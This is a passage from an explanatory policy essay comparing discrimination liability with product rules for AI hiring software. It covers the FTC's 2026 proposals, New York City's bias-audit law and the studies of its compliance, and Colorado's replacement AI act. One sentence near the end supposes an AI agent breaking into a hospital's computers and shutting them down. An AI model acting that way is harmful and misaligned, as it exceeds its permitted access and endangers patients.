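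The ACLU also disputes the FTC's account of what customers expect, arguing that an employer that buys hiring software could reasonably assume it complies with the law, including state law. The FTC offered no evidence to the contrary, but the ACLU's own evidence is also thin. It cites a survey in which 91% of British adults wanted AI to treat people fairly, but what British adults want is weak evidence of what American employers think they are buying.

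Its best argument concerns federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides a conflicting state law. A court generally has to find that a company cannot obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs what Congress intended. Judges decide this for themselves in each case, and an agency's assertion of a conflict is not enough. The FTC's own proposal makes it difficult to prove that a developer cannot obey both laws, because the developer can do so if it can follow Colorado's law and avoid deception by telling customers about it.

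Other critics object to the FTC judging accuracy at all. EFF (2026), writing with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, warns that vague standards would let officials informally pressure AI companies over what their systems produce. In *Public Comment re*, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute agree with the FTC that state AI laws raise free-speech problems but question whether federal regulators should decide which models are accurate.

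### One tool, opposite ends

The FTC has now used nonbinding statements and an old, general statute to push developers in both directions.

| | Unfair discrimination, 2022–2024 | Suppressed accuracy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Section 5 | "Unfair" practices | "Deceptive" practices |
| Alleged wrong | Unjustified unequal results | Secretly altering results, including to make them more equal |
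| Pressure on our developer | Narrow the gap | Leave the gap, or disclose the change |
| Public comment | No | Yes |
| Court ruling on the FTC's theory | None | None |

The current FTC deserves some credit for requesting comments, which BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls a "curious step" for a policy statement. Deception is also a more natural subject for a consumer protection agency than discrimination. The FTC should take action against a vendor that lies about how its hiring software works, whatever the lie is about.

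The July proposal's attempt to displace state law is much harder to defend, especially by the standards the FTC adopted in August. The FTC argued then that courts should distrust an agency that claims to find a sweeping new power in an old statute. It also complained that the unfair-discrimination theory would shift power from the states by displacing their choices about whom to protect and what conduct to prohibit, yet the July proposal would displace those same choices in Colorado.

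Guidance is much better at ending federal enforcement than at creating lasting duties, because ending enforcement depends less on courts. When the FTC announces that it will stop enforcing a law, the policy works immediately, because only the FTC has to follow it. A company that an agency wants to change its software can wait to see whether anyone sues and whether a judge agrees. Officials who want developers to keep testing for discrimination after the next election need a statute, a regulation that courts will uphold, or a judgment that a later commission cannot simply agree to modify.

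## Have product rules done better?

New York City, Colorado and the European Union all put their rules for AI into binding law, which an agency cannot withdraw on its own as it can guidance. Only New York City's rules have applied to hiring software so far. Colorado replaced its 2024 act before it took effect, and the EU has postponed its requirements for hiring tools. Most of the evidence on how these rules work in hiring therefore comes from New York City.

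### What 155 students found in New York City

New York City delayed its law twice while it wrote the detailed rules, and began enforcing it in July 2023. That autumn, for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the bias audits and notices that the law requires from employers using hiring software. They searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

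Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with nothing on its website might not use hiring software, or might use it without having heard of the law. It might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. It might send its notices by email or post, which the law allows, and the students would not have seen these because they did not apply for jobs. Or it might have put the documents somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is obeying the law.

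Much of the uncertainty comes from letting employers decide whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Our employer needs an audit because it rejects 1,520 résumés on their scores alone. Another company could buy the same program and treat the score as one of several equal factors, and it would need no audit. Title VII has no such exception, since an employer must answer for any selection practice that causes an unequal effect.

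Employers used this freedom. The researchers wrote to the companies in the study, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that other employers were also avoiding the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

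### What the published audits leave out

The audits that employers published contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York City took down an audit with ratios below 0.80, and the researchers could not establish why.

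An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason not to disclose it. The penalty for a missing audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Wright and colleagues suspect that lawyers sometimes advise clients to risk the fine. Their data are consistent with this but do not prove it, and their sample leans towards the professional employers that hire Cornell graduates.

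A later study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), *Auditing the Audits*, looked at more audits and found problems in how employers and auditors had calculated the results. They spent hundreds of hours collecting all the audits they could find up to early November 2024. The 116 they found covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report said that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. This software often includes automated screening, but not all of it falls under the city's law.

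Many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a large gap. Suppose an audit reports that 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A passed and 250 of 1,000 from group B, a ratio of 0.83. Another 200 applicants did not state their race, and 20 of them passed. If all 200 belonged to group B, its pass rate would be 270 of 1,200, or 22.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits did not suggest a breach of the four-fifths rule, but that once they allowed for missing data, the tools could often be in breach.

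The ratio an audit reports can also differ from the one applicants face. For software that only scores people, the audit compares the share of each group scoring above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If our program counted as a scoring tool and its scores followed the bell curves assumed earlier, about 58% of group A and 42% of group B would score above the median. The audit would report a ratio of 0.73, while applicants faced a ratio of 0.60.

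### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors judged enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

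The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Neither review covered the far larger number of companies that had published nothing.

Kelley and Rogers call the law a failure partly because the department cannot start an investigation by itself. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows the department to act without a complaint and that the department rarely did so. If the auditors are right, the city could have enforced its law better without amending it.

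The department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether companies renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to find out why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported, or to investigate all of the potential violations the comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

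A department that waits for complaints is unlikely to find much evidence, because it relies on the same uninformed applicants that product rules were meant to help.

### How Colorado's 2024 act ended

Governor Jared Polis asked legislators to "fine tune" Colorado's act on the day he signed it in May 2024. They tried to amend it in a regular and a special session in 2025, but according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could agree only to delay its start from February to 30 June 2026.

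On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block the act. It argued that the act violated free speech, burdened commerce between states, denied equal protection and was unconstitutionally vague. A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it requires, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*, from the legal news service Mealey's, reports that xAI faulted the definitions of "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". xAI said this vagueness invited arbitrary enforcement because only the attorney general could enforce the act.

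The vagueness claim was stronger for "high-risk" than for "algorithmic discrimination". Whether a system was high-risk depended on the phrase "substantial factor", on which the state's own task force had failed to agree. The definition of algorithmic discrimination at least referred to existing law, which employers already have to follow.

The Justice Department (2026) joined the lawsuit two weeks later, objecting to the act's exception for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This made the challenge part of the wider federal pressure on state AI laws.

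Colorado's attorney general did not try to enforce the act during the case, and he and xAI jointly asked for a pause. The court ordered him not to enforce the act, or any law replacing it that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), did not decide whether the act was vague. According to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026), enforcement was still suspended in October.

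By then Colorado had replaced the act itself. Legislators introduced the new bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 act, which he called "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

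### What Colorado dropped and what it kept

The new act imposes no duty of care and does not require impact assessments or a risk management programme. Developers also no longer have to tell the attorney general about discrimination they discover (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, calls the dropped provisions "important safety and testing requirements".

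The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mainly gives people information and a chance to object. From 1 January 2027, an employer must tell applicants if software will materially influence its decision, and a prominent notice on its website can be enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must describe in plain language the decision and the part the software played. This could require less detail than the 2024 act, which required the main reasons for the decision, but the attorney general has to write rules on what the description must contain.

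A rejected applicant can ask to correct false information, such as a wrong employment date, but not the score the program produced from it. The applicant can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply defer to the software.

Our employer could manage the reviews. If a tenth of its 1,520 rejected applicants asked for one and each took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 38 hours in total. A reviewer might well reinstate an applicant whose résumé the program had misread. But someone who reads résumés one at a time is unlikely to notice that group B passes 60% as often as group A, and the new act doesn't require anyone to compare the two groups.

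The new act expressly excludes advertising, which settles one of Ball's questions about the 2024 model. Which other uses it covers is still open to argument. The act replaces "substantial factor" with "materially influences," meaning that the software's output affects the outcome of a decision and is more than a trivial factor. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), this probably covers more software than before. The US Chamber of Commerce already objects that the attorney general's draft rules apply the phrase too broadly.

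The Chamber also objects to the timing. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect, because the rules will appear only shortly before 1 January. The attorney general has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw correctly replies that this promise does not bind future enforcement decisions, and adds that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs.

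Colorado does not seem to be preparing for much enforcement, either. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new act in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. The act will be in force for only half of that year, but this is still very little for a law covering jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must also usually give the company 60 days to fix it before suing.

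### Who is liable in Colorado

The most consequential part of the new act may be its statement that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's older anti-discrimination statutes when software materially influences a decision. A rejected applicant still cannot sue over a missing notice, but can sue over discrimination as before. An applicant suing a developer under Colorado law should be able to avoid most of the dispute in Mobley's case over whether Workday was an employer's agent.

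Courts will divide responsibility according to fault. Suppose a judge awards $100,000 to applicants whom our program rejected unlawfully, and finds the developer 60% at fault for training the model on biased ratings and the employer 40% at fault for ignoring a warning. The developer owes $60,000 and cannot use its contract to make the employer pay that sum, because the act voids such clauses. The developer is not liable if the employer used the program in a way the developer had not intended, documented or advertised.

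Goodwin expects this to push companies back towards the testing the legislature has just stopped requiring, because each side will want proof that it took reasonable care. The prediction is plausible, particularly for developers that used to leave the legal risk to their customers, but it depends on people bringing lawsuits. The notices make suing a little easier, though the lack of group results doesn't help.

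The new act also drops the presumption of reasonable care that worried EFF. Complying with SB 26-189 is no defence to a claim under any other law.

### The European delay

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk hiring software were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The lack of technical standards partly justified the delay, but because of it, nobody yet knows whether examining training data and keeping technical files makes hiring software less discriminatory. Estimates of the act's cost are also still forecasts.

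### The two approaches compared

| | Discrimination liability | Product rules |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After a rejection, and often years after | Before use and at intervals, once the rules are in force |
| Who must act | A rejected applicant or an agency has to bring a case | The developer or employer has to comply, and an agency has to check |
| What must be proved | A practice caused an unequal effect, and it was unjustified or a better alternative existed | The software was covered and the company missed a duty; no proof of harm |
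| Cost to compliant companies | No required tests or forms, but an unpredictable risk of litigation | Notices, tests or records for every covered system, including harmless ones |
| Who learns of a problem | Mostly the two sides of a lawsuit, and sometimes only the company's lawyers | The public in New York City, if the employer publishes; individual applicants in Colorado; regulators in the EU |
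| Ease of repeal | Hard where Congress wrote it into statute; easier for regulations and guidance | A vote of the legislature, which took Colorado two weeks |

Product rules should have a clear advantage on timing, but delays have removed much of it. Mobley sued in February 2023, five months before New York City began enforcing its law. Although his case has moved slowly, it has produced rulings on who can be liable. Over the same period, Colorado and the EU have postponed the start dates of their rules.

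A missing audit is also easier to prove than a disparate impact, at least in principle. An inspector doesn't need a statistician to see that an employer has posted nothing. But in New York City, the inspector would also have to show that the employer gave the software enough weight for the law to apply, which requires inside knowledge of how the employer makes decisions. A plaintiff suing over discrimination needs similar knowledge, but can use a court's power to obtain it.

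Neither approach is sure to last. Title VII's disparate-impact provision has survived for 35 years, but federal agencies have stopped enforcing it and have deleted similar rules under Title VI. Colorado's act was binding law, but it lasted only two years and never applied to a company. It had little time to gather defenders, because no applicant had yet received a notice under it and no employer had built a testing programme around it and wanted competitors to do the same.

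### Evidence for lawsuits

Product rules can supply the facts that discrimination cases lack. Mobley had to guess that software was involved. Under Colorado's new act, an applicant in his position should learn of the software's role within 30 days, and can ask for its name, version and developer, and the kinds of personal data it used. With those details, the applicant could name a specific practice to challenge.

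The applicant still needs the pass rate for each group. New York City's audits provide it, but few applicants will have both an audit and a notice. Wright and colleagues found only 11 employers that had posted an audit and a notice that seemed to meet the law's requirements. Published audits may also disappear. Gerchick and colleagues noticed new audits replacing old ones at the same web address, so an applicant rejected in March might find only the results for a later version of the software.

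Product rules, in turn, depend on discrimination law. New York City sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has a reason to fix the program only if somebody might use that figure in court. The EEOC no longer pursues such cases, so the threat comes mainly from private lawsuits and state agencies.

California links the two in another way. Its new privacy regulations, which also start on 1 January 2027, generally require a business to offer an alternative or a human appeal when software makes an important decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes an exception for hiring software that businesses use only to assess whether someone can do the job, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants the exception would be wise to collect the kind of evidence it would need to defend itself under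 Title VII.

The more an audit helps people sue, the more an employer gains by hiding it or by deciding that the law doesn't cover its software. A legislature could bar the use of published audits in court, but then a bad ratio would have no consequences. It would be better to make withholding an audit worse for an employer than publishing a bad result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format. If employers also had to register all the hiring software they use, including programs they think the law doesn't cover, missing audits would be easy to spot. The city would need larger penalties too, since a company facing a multimillion-dollar lawsuit may still prefer to pay the fine.

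### Harms outside discrimination law

Discrimination law protects people from unequal treatment or effects based on listed traits, in listed areas of life such as work and housing. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and shut them down, it could harm every patient regardless of race or sex, without any employer or landlord making a decision about them. New York City's audit law and Colorado's notice law would not help either, because both concern decisions about individuals. Members of Congress proposed several bills in 2026 to address such dangers by creating a federal regulator for the most capable models and letting the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December, according to the publication Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).
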